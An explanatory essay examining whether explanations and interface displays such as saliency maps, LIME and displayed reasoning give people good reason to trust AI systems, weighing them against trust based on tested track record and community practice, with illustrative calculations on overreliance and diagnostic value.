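# Can explanations and interface tools justify trust in AI systems?

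## What it means for a display to justify trust

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to show people why an AI system produced a given output. In a typical medical case, a doctor views a chest X-ray alongside an AI system's diagnosis of pneumonia. The image has a heat map over it, red across the lower part of the right lung and fading to blue elsewhere. According to the software that drew the map, the red areas contributed most to the diagnosis. The doctor uses the map to judge how far she can rely on the diagnosis when deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics.

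If the method behind the map works as intended, she can conclude only that the pixels in the red area raised the model's score for pneumonia. She cannot yet conclude that the tissue there is infected, because a model can respond to a region for reasons unrelated to infection. Nor does she know that this diagnosis is right, or that the system is good enough for her hospital's scanners and patients. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by almost fifty researchers, gives a similar case from mammography. A radiologist who has already found a breast lesion and must decide on a biopsy learns nothing from a map that highlights the same lesion.

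### Kinds of display

Researchers call such a heat map a saliency map. It is a feature attribution for an image, meaning that it scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For a patient's record, the attribution can be a short list. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a model that predicts flu and an explanation that lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Both the map and the list are post hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method, or the model itself, produces them after the model has produced its output.

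An interface overlay is anything the interface adds to an output to help people judge it, whether or not it explains anything. For example, a program that transcribes handwritten prescriptions might print words in orange when it is likely to have misread them. Displayed reasoning is the step-by-step text a language model shows as its path to an answer. If a nurse asks a chat assistant for a child's dose of paracetamol, it may write out the child's weight, the dose per kilogram and the multiplication before giving the answer.

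An explanation can look right and still misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed, while plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. A heatmap that highlights cloudy lung tissue is plausible because a radiologist would look there too, but it is unfaithful if the model responded to something else. Afroogh and colleagues warn of cases where radiologists read the highlighted pixels as diseased tissue while the model responds to imaging artefacts or metadata that the map fails to capture. A map can also be faithful but implausible. If it highlights a technician's marker in the corner of the film, it may accurately show that the model relied on the marker, in which case the fault lies with the model.

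A doctor who asks whether the map matches where she would have looked is therefore judging its plausibility. Judging its faithfulness requires testing the model, starting from the formula that defines the map, which she cannot do between patients.

### Trust, reliance and good reason

Trust is willingness to depend on a system or a person under risk. Philosophers who write about trust between people often also require goodwill, which is hard to attribute to software. Trust is an attitude, and experimenters usually measure it by asking people how much they trust the system. Reliance is acting on a system's output, as when a doctor writes the prescription a system recommends, and an observer can record it.

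Trust and reliance can diverge. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how experiments measure both, note that one person may put high trust in a system merely because it agrees with her, while another may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway. As early as 1994, Bauhs and Cooke found that information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, according to Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*.

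Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a system's actual fitness for a stated task in stated conditions. A pneumonia detector may be trustworthy for adults on one make of scanner but not for infants. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is overreliance, and overruling it when it is right is underreliance. Afroogh and colleagues reserve "reliance" for dependence that rests on consistent performance and verifiable outputs, but in the plainer sense a doctor who follows a bad system is also relying on it.

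These terms let us separate two questions that people often confuse, whether a display raises trust and whether it gives good reason to trust. The first is causal, and an experimenter can answer it by showing the display to some people and not to others. The second is normative. It depends on whether what people see bears on the system's trustworthiness, which no survey of their feelings can settle. Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which people's trust was about the same whether they saw genuine explanations or placebos with no useful information. The people who saw placebos were not responding to evidence about the system.

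A sign gives good reason to trust a system's answer if it has diagnostic value, which is how much more often the sign appears when the system is right than when it is wrong. If the software draws a heat map for every X-ray, the presence of a map has no diagnostic value, but some feature of the map might. Suppose the red area falls inside the lungs in nearly all of the right diagnoses but only half of the wrong ones. Red that stays inside the lungs is then evidence that the diagnosis is right. The doctor cannot learn those rates from the map in front of her, so somebody has to collect many cases, find out which diagnoses were right, and count how often the red stayed inside the lungs in each group.

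Older research on automation set a somewhat different standard. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, Muir published a model for calibrating users' trust in decision aids in 1987, and Lee and Moray described calibration in 1994 as the correspondence between a person's trust in an automated system and the system's capability. This match is worth having, but it can happen by luck. A doctor who trusts an excellent system because its colours look professional has the right amount of trust for a bad reason. If an update makes the system worse but keeps the same colours, she will trust it as much as before.

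### An illustrative calculation

The difference matters in practice because the easiest thing to measure is how often people accept the AI's answers. In a hypothetical example, an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 80 right. A user accepts or overrules each answer, once without a display and once with one. Since there are only two possible answers, overruling a wrong one gives the right one.

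| Illustrative figures, 100 cases | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, user accepts | 68 | 76 |
| AI right, user overrules (underreliance) | 12 | 4 |
| AI wrong, user accepts (overreliance) | 8 | 16 |
| AI wrong, user overrules | 12 | 4 |
| User agrees with AI | 76% | 92% |
| User's final answer is right | 80% | 80% |

Agreement rises by sixteen points, but accuracy does not change. A vendor who reported only the rise in agreement could present the display as a success. The display made the user more likely to accept outputs, whether right or wrong. Acceptance of right outputs rose from 85% (68 of 80) to 95%, while acceptance of wrong outputs rose from 40% (8 of 20) to 80%. Because right outputs are four times as common as wrong ones, the ten-point rise in accepting right outputs exactly offsets the forty-point rise in accepting wrong ones. The accuracy figure therefore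 does not show that the user has become much worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

Whether the display helps also depends on how accurate the AI is. If the user keeps the same habits but the system moves to a hospital where it is right in only 60 of 100 cases, the user gets 75 cases right without the display and 65 with it. If the system is right in 90 of 100 cases, the user averages 82.5 without the display and 87.5 with it. A display with this effect helps only if the system is more than 80% accurate, and the user cannot tell from the display whether it is.

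In the original example, the user does no better than the AI alone, with or without the display, so the pair falls short of complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Raees and Papangelis note more generally that one cannot tell from agreement whether people were right when they went along with the AI, or how its advice changed what they did. From 729 search results, they kept 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. They excluded several that had recorded only measures such as accuracy, agreement or changes of decision.

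### Where the claim came from

The idea that explanations produce trust took its present form in 2016, when Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME, a method for explaining the output of any classifier using only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME takes one input, such as an email, and makes many copies with some of the words missing. It runs the model on each copy, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a simple linear formula that approximates the model's outputs for similar inputs. The words with the largest weights in the formula are the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

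Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it, and offered explanations to help with both. They were less careful to separate the causal question of whether explanations increase trust from the normative question of whether they justify it. They worried that people will not use a model they do not trust, and cited findings that explanations make people more willing to accept film recommendations. In one example, an image classifier mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. They wrote that such an explanation "enhances trust in the classifier" despite the error, because it shows that the classifier is not behaving unreasonably.

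The experiments with LIME are mostly about discovering that a model does not deserve trust. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on the usual test data, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". Its accuracy was 57.3% on web pages about religion from outside the dataset. A version trained on cleaned data scored lower on the usual test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning were good at picking the better classifier once they saw explanations from both.

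The best-known experiment used a model that told wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and asked whether they would trust the model in the real world. Ten said yes. After the students saw LIME's explanations for the same predictions, only three said yes, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The explanations gave the students good reason to trust the model less. The result is modest, however, because the researchers had built the model to fail and showed the students no sound model for comparison. The experiment therefore did not test whether explanations would have left trust in a good model intact.

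Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that explanations help people trust and use machine learning well "if the explanations are faithful and intelligible". *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) addressed the first condition, faithfulness, and highlighted sources of uncertainty in how LIME fits its explanations.

DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded this idea through a call for proposals in August 2016. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), set the goal of enabling end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, and it listed LIME among the promising directions. The intended users were people such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue. The word "appropriately" rules out trust for its own sake, and Gunning and Aha kept it when they described the programme in *DARPA's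 Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*. DARPA also asked evaluators to compare the new systems with existing ones that had only a basic interface, and acknowledged that measuring the effectiveness of an explanation was itself a research problem.

The EU's expert group on AI made the link to trust more directly in its 2019 guidelines, where it called explicability "crucial for building and maintaining users' trust in AI systems". The web page *Explicability* reproduces the passage. In it, the group acknowledged that it is not always possible to explain why a model gave a particular output, and suggested traceability, auditability and open communication about capabilities for those cases.

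EU law has moved towards a right to explanation. Lawyers long disagreed over whether the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, contained one, but opinion now leans towards yes, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society. The EU's AI Act includes the right explicitly. As the European Commission's *Article 86* page summarises it, people significantly affected by certain high-risk systems can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the decision from the organisation that used the system. The case for such a right does not depend on trust, though, because someone who wants to contest a refusal needs to know the grounds for it whether or not she trusts the system.

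### Communities of practice

The rival account of trust borrows the idea of a "community of practice" from the study of learning. Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger introduced the term in 1991, and Wenger developed it further in 1998, according to Learning Theories' *Communities of Practice (Lave and Wenger)*. A community of practice is a group of people who share a concern for something they do and learn to do it better through regular contact. Such a group needs a domain, a community and a practice, and newcomers enter it by doing simple, low-risk parts of the work while experienced members supervise. One example in Wenger-Trayner's *Communities of practice* is a network of surgeons who explore new techniques. Over time, the members develop a shared standard of competent work.

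On the rival view, people have good reason to trust an AI system when a community competent in the work has used it for a long time, tested it against outcomes and held its members accountable for how they use it. A display at the moment of decision may help such a community find faults, but it cannot replace that record.

In Afroogh and colleagues' version of this view, qualified experts check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real-world results, and everyone else relies on those experts, much as patients take a prescribed drug without knowing how it works.

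The causal and normative questions apply to communities as well. A profession can come to trust a tool through habit, or because a respected hospital bought it first. Wenger-Trayner warns that communities of practice can become "stale, defensive, or siloed". A department that has used a diagnostic system for ten years without counting its errors may trust it a great deal without having good evidence that it works.

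## Arguments for and against resting trust on explanations

Researchers often assume that people will trust an AI system more if it explains its outputs. Kästner and colleagues named this the "explainability-trust hypothesis" in 2021, according to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on user trust. The case that explanations also give people good reason to trust runs roughly as follows:

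1. A person should depend on a system's output only if she has good reason to think it is right.
2. An explanation shows her which features of the input led the system to that output.
3. If she knows the subject, she can judge whether those features are good grounds for it.
4. Outputs that rest on good grounds are right more often than outputs that rest on bad ones.
5. So an explanation can give her good reason to trust some outputs and distrust others.

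*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) makes the conclusion more precise by tying trust to a "contract", a stated function that the system is supposed to perform, such as reaching a certain accuracy on chest X-rays of adults. Explanations should raise trust in a system that can fulfil its contract and lower trust in one that cannot. The argument above is a case for what Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust, which comes from observing how a system reasons, as opposed to extrinsic trust, which comes from observing how it behaves.

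Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, describe a situation in which the argument for resting trust on explanations is persuasive. A dermatologist and an AI classifier disagree about whether a skin lesion is cancer. The classifier is on average more accurate than doctors with his level of experience, so he hesitates to overrule it. He then sees on a heat map that the pixels that contributed most to the classifier's answer are far from the lesion. Those pixels are unlikely to have anything to do with cancer, so he keeps his own diagnosis. He could not have learned from the classifier's average accuracy that this particular answer was suspect.

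The dermatologist needs considerable medical knowledge to draw that conclusion. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) point out that a clinician with no other information cannot assess an explanation. She has to rely on evidence that the system works, as she would if it had explained nothing. A clinician who does have other information can weigh an unexplained output alongside it, though Blackman and Veerapen accept that an explanation might make this easier. They reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. Opponents of such a requirement draw on the philosopher Alex John London, who puts accuracy first, while supporters draw on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who would make explainability a fifth principle of medical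 ethics.

### How much a convincing map is worth

Whether good grounds go with right outputs is a question of frequencies, and Bayes' rule converts those frequencies into a degree of confidence. Let R mean that the output is right and C that the doctor finds the map convincing. Then:

P(R | C) = P(C | R) × P(R) / [P(C | R) × P(R) + P(C | not R) × P(not R)]

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and a doctor finds the map convincing for 90% of right outputs and 85% of wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, she sees 720 convincing maps on right outputs and 170 on wrong ones. When a map convinces her, the output is therefore right in 720 of 890 cases, or about 81%, compared with the 80% she could expect before looking at the map. If the map convinced her for only 30% of wrong outputs, the output would be right in 720 of 780 cases, or about 92%.

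| Illustrative figures, 80% of outputs right | Weak map | Strong map |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing when the output is right | 90% | 90% |
| Convincing when the output is wrong | 85% | 30% |
| Chance of a right output, map convincing | 81% | 92% |
| Chance of a right output, map unconvincing | 73% | 36% |

The strong map is most useful when the doctor finds it unconvincing, because she should then usually overrule the system. With the weak map, she would do best to accept the output every time (for a yes-or-no question where both kinds of error are equally bad), so looking at the map wouldn't improve her decisions.

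A developer who tested both maps only on correct outputs would find them equally good. According to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, researchers who connect explanation with trust similarly tend to focus on how explanations signal correct predictions and neglect how they might expose wrong ones.

The answer also depends on the system's accuracy. At a hospital where the system is right only 60% of the time, a convincing strong map raises the chance that its output is right to 82%, so a doctor who still assumed 92% would be overconfident.

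### The rationalisation objection

The calculation applies to any sign that correlates with correct outputs, even one that nobody can explain. The argument for explanations makes the further claim that the map shows what led the model to its output. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known objection to this claim in 2019. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) summarises her objection as saying that post hoc methods only approximate a model's behaviour and give no direct access to the mechanism behind it. LIME's linear formula, for example, is far simpler than the neural network it describes, and for some inputs it gives a different answer. If the two always agreed, the formula could replace the network. On this view, an explanation is like the reason a manager gives for rejecting a candidate he disliked on sight, which fits the decision but may have played no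 part in it.

Rudin prefers models that people can follow directly, such as small decision trees. In a summary that Blackman and Veerapen quote, she responds to the usual worry that these are less accurate by denying that deep learning necessarily predicts better.

Defenders of post hoc methods can accept that LIME's formula differs from the network and sometimes disagrees with it, and still hold that people learn from it, because scientists constantly learn from models that misdescribe their subject. The ideal gas law treats molecules as tiny elastic spheres that do not attract one another. Real molecules are not like this, but the law predicts pressure well in ordinary conditions, and a student who learns it understands gases better. The false assumption makes the law simple enough to use, and the student also learns from it that attraction between molecules hardly matters in those conditions.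 LIME's formula also simplifies in order to be usable, and the patches of a photograph that LIME greys out are those that made little difference to the output.

This reply shows that an approximation can explain something, but it is less helpful to a doctor looking at a single map. Physicists know where the gas law breaks down because they have measured real gases at high pressures and low temperatures. Similar confidence in a simplified account of a neural network is justified only where someone has measured how well the account fits, and Oh acknowledges that many popular methods have proved unreliable in tests.

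Oh defends the use of explanations in scientific research, arguing that researchers can learn from an imperfect explanation if they are open about its limits and test what it suggests against the world. Oh's main example is a 2024 study in which Klein and colleagues trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. Accounts of the disease usually centre on beta cells, which make insulin. Explanation methods indicated that the best model relied instead on two other types of cell and on nerve structures. The explanations also led the researchers to measure the distance from nearby fat cells to the islets, which are clusters of hormone-producing cells. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that the islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes.

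In this example the researchers used the explanations to decide where to look, and the measurements gave them reason to believe what they found. A doctor who has to write a prescription this afternoon cannot take such measurements first. Oh acknowledges that the defence covers predictive models used in science but not generative models such as chat assistants, that it relies on one case study, and that it provides no way to measure whether an explanation is accurate enough for its purpose.

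Oh responds to the charge that people read what they like into explanations by arguing that human experts also explain their intuitive judgements after the fact, and that researchers can at least probe a model's internal states systematically. This is a fair answer to anyone who takes a colleague's account at face value but rejects a machine's, but it doesn't justify taking either at face value.

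### The regress objection

A doctor who is unsure about a diagnostic model might use LIME, an algorithm that generates explanations, to decide whether to trust it. *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* (Natarajan, Binns and colleagues, 2023) argues that trust in an automated explanation, like trust in the system itself, is desirable only if there is good reason for it. The doctor therefore needs a reason to trust LIME. If a third program is used to check LIME, the doctor needs a reason to trust that program too, and so on without end. The paper proposes that developers of explanation methods publish contracts specifying when people can and cannot trust an explanation.

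A contract does not stop the regress by itself, since someone has to check that the method satisfies it. Independent validation can stop the regress by providing that check. Researchers could train a model that they know relies on a marker in the corner of the film, run the explanation method on it, and see whether the method highlights the marker. They need to know the right answer to do this, but not how to explain the explanation method. If the method succeeds on many such models, the doctor has good reason to believe the map it produces for a similar one.

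The regress then ends in a record of tested performance, which is what the rival account bases trust on. If testing can justify trust in LIME without anyone explaining LIME, it can presumably justify trust in the diagnostic model directly.

Defenders of explanations can reply that explanation methods are easier to test than diagnostic models. To test a diagnostic model, researchers need patients whose true condition they eventually learn, which takes ten years for a ten-year cancer prognosis. They can test whether an explanation method is faithful with only some models and a computer. Validated explanations could therefore be useful where outcomes are scarce or slow to arrive. They would still be only part of the evidence, because a doctor would need her own medical knowledge to get from "the model responded to this shadow" to "this patient will probably recover".

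Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI Through Formal XAI*, propose stopping the regress with proof. They argue that the best-known methods give explanations that are unsound or include much more than necessary. A formal explanation might be a list of entries in a patient's record that guarantees the model's output whatever the other entries are, and that includes no unnecessary entries. However, the guarantee covers only the model's behavior. A proof that a certain ward code always makes the model predict pneumonia would not be evidence that any patient on that ward has it.

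### Justification, causality and monitoring

Ferrario and Loi argue that even a faithful explanation, produced by a method that independent researchers have validated, does not justify the doctor's trust in the system. In their account, explainability fosters trust if and only if it supports a justified belief that the system is trustworthy, and that belief leads the person to monitor the system less.

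A belief is justified only if there are good grounds for it. Ferrario and Loi draw on the philosophers Durán and Jongsma, who hold that people can be justified in believing the results of an opaque algorithm if it is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. A doctor might check a system's reliability by comparing its diagnoses with those she would have made without it.

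Causality requires that the system's trustworthiness produce the belief, so that the belief would change if the system got worse. Ferrario and Loi take this condition from Jacovi and colleagues, who would test it by varying a system's trustworthiness in an experiment and measuring whether trust changes with it.

Ferrario and Loi hold that trusting something means relying on it with little or no monitoring. They find the same idea in the philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. O'Neill warned against trying to rebuild public trust through ever tighter institutional control, because control shows a lack of trust.

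Four imaginary doctors show that belief in an AI system and monitoring of it can vary independently. The first has used the system many times, knows its typical errors and has discussed its design with the engineers, so she rarely checks it, with good reason. The second also has good reason to think the system is useful, but she keeps checking because she knows it sometimes makes obvious mistakes. The third rarely checks because his colleagues like the system and it is easy to use, which is no basis for trust. The fourth started work a few days ago, has no opinion of the system yet and checks everything.

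Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can put any of the other doctors in the position of the one who knows the system well. A heat map shows how the system arrived at an output, but a doctor needs to know how often its outputs are right, which ordinary validation can establish without explanations. If she uses the map to examine a suspicious output, she is monitoring the system, which on their account is the opposite of trusting it. Explanations may help engineers find and fix faults before release, but the improved model's tested reliability is then what justifies trust. They argue that it would be a mistake to trust an explainable model tested on limited data more than an unexplainable one that has succeeded in many more, and more diverse, cases.

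Ferrario and Loi allow one exception. A patient usually depends on a doctor and a system working together. If explanations help the doctor catch the system's errors, as in the dermatologist's case, the pair becomes more reliable and the patient has better reason to trust it. The public can then trust AI in medicine partly because doctors do not trust it completely. Patients rarely see figures on how well a particular doctor works with a particular system, so Ferrario and Loi suggest using explainability as a proxy.

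It is a good stand-in only if doctors who see explanations catch more errors. Ferrario and Loi argue from first principles and leave that question to experiments. In the illustrative calculation above, only the strong map would help a doctor catch errors.

Their case against the user's trust also depends on how they define trust. If trust only means being willing to depend on something under risk, a doctor can study the map, find it convincing and then trust the diagnosis enough to prescribe. An explanation with high diagnostic value would give her good reason to trust that one output. Their other point still holds under this definition, because she cannot learn from one map how often the system is right.

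### How explanation and trust pull against each other

Ferrario and Loi ask when explanations produce justified trust, while *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* asks whether explanations are still useful once people trust the system. The paper argues that people benefit from an explanation only if they read it critically and are prepared to reject the output. It also adopts the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's view of trust as an "unquestioning attitude", which involves putting questions about reliability out of mind. A hospital that wants its doctors both to trust a system and to scrutinise its explanations is therefore asking for incompatible attitudes.

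A doctor who has accepted 500 good recommendations in a row has little reason to study the explanation for the next one, but an explanation she skips cannot protect the patient. If she studies every explanation as carefully as the first, the system may save her hardly any time.

To avoid this conflict, doctors could scrutinise every explanation during a trial period and then stop, but the explanations would then do little for them in routine use. *Attitudinal Tensions* suggests having different people check the explanations and use the outputs. For example, a review team might study the explanations for a sample of cases while doctors on the ward simply use the outputs. This removes the conflict, but the ward doctors' trust then rests on the review team's work rather than on explanations they have read themselves. The paper also notes that explanations remain useful for tracing the cause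 of a malfunction after it has done harm.

The conflict is less sharp if trust comes in degrees. A doctor might trust the system with common infections and read the explanation only when the patient is unusual. But she would then need to recognise unusual cases without first reading their explanations.

### When explanation fails between honest parties

The arguments so far assume that the person receives an explanation she can follow. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that she may not, even if she and the explainer are honest, rational and share some knowledge. In the model, the explainer knows N_R concepts, including the one to be explained. The listener knows N_K of the others, but neither party knows which ones they share. The explainer tries one concept after another until he finds one that the listener knows, then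 builds a chain from it to the new concept.

The expected number of attempts is N_R / (N_K + 1), where N_R is the number of concepts the explainer knows and N_K is the number of those the listener shares. If the explainer knows 100 concepts, an explanation takes 10 attempts on average when the listener shares 9 of them and 4 when the listener shares 24. If the explainer knows 1,000 concepts and the listener still shares only 9, it takes 100. An expert's extra knowledge therefore makes explanation slower unless the listener shares more of it.

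Each attempt takes time, and each failure is evidence that the two have less in common than they hoped. Suppose they start out considering every amount of overlap equally likely. The first attempt then has a one in two chance of success. After one failure the chance is one in three, and after two it is one in four. Suppose also that a successful explanation is worth ten minutes of their time and each attempt takes three. The first attempt is worth five minutes on average and the second 3.3, but the third is worth only 2.5, less than the three minutes it takes, so it is rational to stop after two failures. If the listener knew 9 of the explainer's 99 other concepts, the two would give up without finding a shared one about 83% of the time.

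Confidence helps people persist. Truong and colleagues ran simulations with 300 concepts and an expected overlap of 10. When the parties were fairly sure of the overlap, early failures raised the expected value of the next attempt because fewer concepts were left to try. When they were unsure, the expected value fell from the start.

Truong and colleagues regard their assumptions as generous, since the explainer can move from any concept to any other and the listener accepts a chain of any length. But the assumptions are also harsh in one respect, because the explainer never asks the listener what she knows. A good teacher would ask, and a chat assistant can try many approaches in seconds. The model shows that explanation can fail between willing parties, but not how often this happens in practice.

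Truong and colleagues conclude that people may have to trust systems that nobody can explain to them in the time available. Having to depend on a system is not evidence that it is trustworthy, and they warn that a language model can produce a compelling but spurious explanation, and that people who believe it may ask for fewer explanations in future. They consider even well-placed trust second best, because someone who accepts an answer without understanding it cannot adapt it to a new problem or pass it on properly. They recommend that AI systems earn trust through independent verification and a record of reliability in a particular domain, much as calculators did. Shen goes further in *Trust in AI* (2022), arguing that interacting with a system as a black box is both necessary and sufficient for trust.

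## Arguments for resting trust on track record and community practice

When people say a system has earned trust through use, they may mean that it has given correct answers in tests, or that a community of practice has learned to use it well and takes responsibility for the results. Either can be true without the other. A laboratory can measure a pneumonia detector's accuracy on thousands of X-rays before any doctor has worked with it. A radiology department can also build careful habits around a detector, such as second readings and a named doctor who is responsible for mistakes, even if nobody has measured the detector's accuracy on its own.

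### Trust based on tested behaviour

Shen's argument in *Trust in AI* treats an AI system as a tool, a function that turns inputs into outputs and has no motives. Whether to trust it then depends on what outputs it will give. The user first sets a contract of the kind that Jacovi and colleagues describe, for example that the system will find at least 95% of pneumonias in adults at her hospital. She then estimates:

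P(the system fulfils the contract | her evidence about its behaviour)

Shen calls this probability a trustworthiness score, though it reflects how much she knows as well as how fit the system is.

Her evidence consists of what Shen calls behaviour certificates. Each pairs a finding with a conclusion about how the system behaves. For example, if a classifier recognises a photograph but fails on a rotated copy, it will probably fail on other rotated photographs. Shen grades certificates by how well the conclusion follows from the finding, how much it bears on the contract and how easy it is to understand. A mathematical proof about a network's design may score high on correctness but low on relevance and clarity.

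How much evidence someone can gather depends on her access to the model, which Shen arranges as a ladder.

| Level | Access to the model | What the person can find out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not know it exists | Nothing |
| 1 | Knows of it but can run it only to a limited extent | Examples of inputs and outputs |
| 2 | Can run it at will but cannot see inside | How it performs on any task and dataset |
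| 3 | Can run it at will and see inside | What it has learned and how it reaches its outputs |

Shen claims that level 2 is sufficient for trust. If trust depends only on whether the model will fulfil its contract, someone who can run it on any data can find that out without looking inside. Shen also argues by analogy that running the model is necessary. Programmers can check a few lines of code by reading them, but they have to test a long program. Doctors likewise expect trials of a new drug even when chemists have a good theory of how it works.

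The argument supports less than the paper's subtitle suggests. Shen allows that someone who understands a simple model may be able to judge it without running it, and so claims only that Level 2 access is necessary for "many real problems". Level 2 access is sufficient in principle for evaluating a model, but the evaluation may take enormous effort and also requires suitable data. A doctor who can run the detector as often as she likes still cannot measure its accuracy on infants if she has no infant X-rays with known diagnoses.

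The philosophers Durán and Formanek reached a similar view of computer simulations in 2018, which they called computational reliabilism. It builds on Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can describe that process. Most people can't explain how their eyes work, but they are justified in believing that there is a bus in front of them when they see one. According to Koskinen's *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2023), Durán and Formanek hold that scientists may rely on a simulation they cannot follow if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. The evidence can come from checking the program, comparing its results with the world, testing whether the results survive small changes, the program's history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán and Jongsma,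 whose work Ferrario and Loi draw on, defended opaque algorithms in medicine on similar grounds in 2021.

### Conditions that no trial has covered

*Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues) describes a system that reads chest X-rays. When it finds nothing wrong, it writes the report itself, and no radiologist needs to look at the X-ray. In a test on about 10,000 X-rays from Finland, it flagged 99.8% of the abnormal ones and cleared 36.4% of the normal ones. If a hospital took 1,000 chest X-rays a week, 300 of them abnormal, the system would at these rates clear about 255 normal X-rays a week and miss about three abnormal ones every five weeks.

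A hospital with older scanners, or in a city where tuberculosis is common, cannot assume those rates will hold. If it has plenty of its own films with confirmed diagnoses, it can run the system on them and estimate the rates directly. Otherwise it has to infer them from evidence from elsewhere. Shen notes that people working on early medical models often concluded too readily from good results at one hospital that a model would do well at another.

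Making a trial bigger doesn't show how a system performs on the kinds of cases the trial left out. If a system makes no dangerous errors in 3,000 cases, we can be 95% confident that its rate of such errors is below about 1 in 1,000, but only for cases from the same population. If the trial included no infants, it provides no estimate for infants, however many adults took part.

Computational reliabilism has the same difficulty. A process is reliable over some range of cases, and a detector may be reliable for chest X-rays in general but unreliable for those of infants. An infant's film belongs to both groups, and the theory has no rule for which group counts. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. In practice, reliabilists can use robustness tests, such as degrading good films to imitate an older scanner, and expert knowledge, such as a paediatric radiologist's judgement of whether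 infants' lungs look different enough to matter. Shen similarly recommends testing on substitute data and starting from pessimistic assumptions, because models often learn shortcuts that stop working in new settings.

Untested conditions are also where looking inside a model can be most useful, although an explanation can more easily give good reason to distrust a system there than to trust it. Shen gives the example of an image classifier that recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it. Knowing this, we can predict without new photographs that it will do badly on sauce without a spoon. A hospital that learned that a detector relied on another hospital's film markers could reject it on similar grounds. Learning that a detector responds to the right part of the lung gives much weaker grounds for trusting it, because it may still misjudge what it finds there.

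### Trust among scientists

The case for community practice starts with how scientists depend on one another. Research teams often produce results that no single member could vouch for. A geneticist, for example, may lack the expertise to check her co-author's statistics. The philosopher John Hardwig, who began the modern discussion of this problem in 1985, argued that such dependence is unavoidable. Koskinen explains that, as a result, either only the team as a whole knows the result, or each member can know it even though trust in her colleagues replaces part of her own justification. Hardwig called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

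Hardwig meant trust in a moral sense. Philosophers often distinguish this from reliance by asking whether a failure would be a betrayal or only a disappointment, a test that goes back to a 1986 paper by Annette Baier. A statistician who invents data betrays the geneticist, whereas a freezer that fails and ruins her samples only disappoints her. Moral trust is narrower than willingness to depend on something under risk, because a person can also be willing to depend on a freezer.

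The philosopher Torsten Wilholt adds that scientists trust one another to make acceptable value judgements. For example, a pathologist who sorts cells into healthy and cancerous has to decide how many extra false alarms to accept to avoid missing one cancer.

Scientists are selective about whom they trust in this way. They train newcomers, review each other's papers, criticise each other's findings and keep records so that others can check the work later. Koskinen regards these controls as essential because moral trust in colleagues is acceptable in science only if it is rational.

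### Koskinen's dilemma

Scientists have long used instruments they do not understand. On the usual view, they trust the people who built the instruments, much as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers. A biologist may not understand how a microscope works, but someone else understands the optics and can take responsibility for them.

Koskinen argues that many AI systems break this arrangement because they have what the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls essential epistemic opacity. A process is opaque in this sense if people, given their natural limits, could never know everything that bears on its result. The biologist could study optics, but not even the developers of a large neural network can follow all of its calculations. Koskinen concludes that a scientist who uses the network relies on it blindly, because it cannot take responsibility and nobody understands it well enough to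 take full responsibility on its behalf.

If philosophers maintain that science rests on moral trust between accountable people, they must therefore conclude that much AI-based science fails to meet that standard. To accept AI-based science as it is, they need a new account of what justifies scientists in depending on results they cannot check. Koskinen thinks that Durán and Formanek describe current practice well but leave out responsibility. She does not object to using opaque systems to suggest hypotheses that scientists then test by other means.

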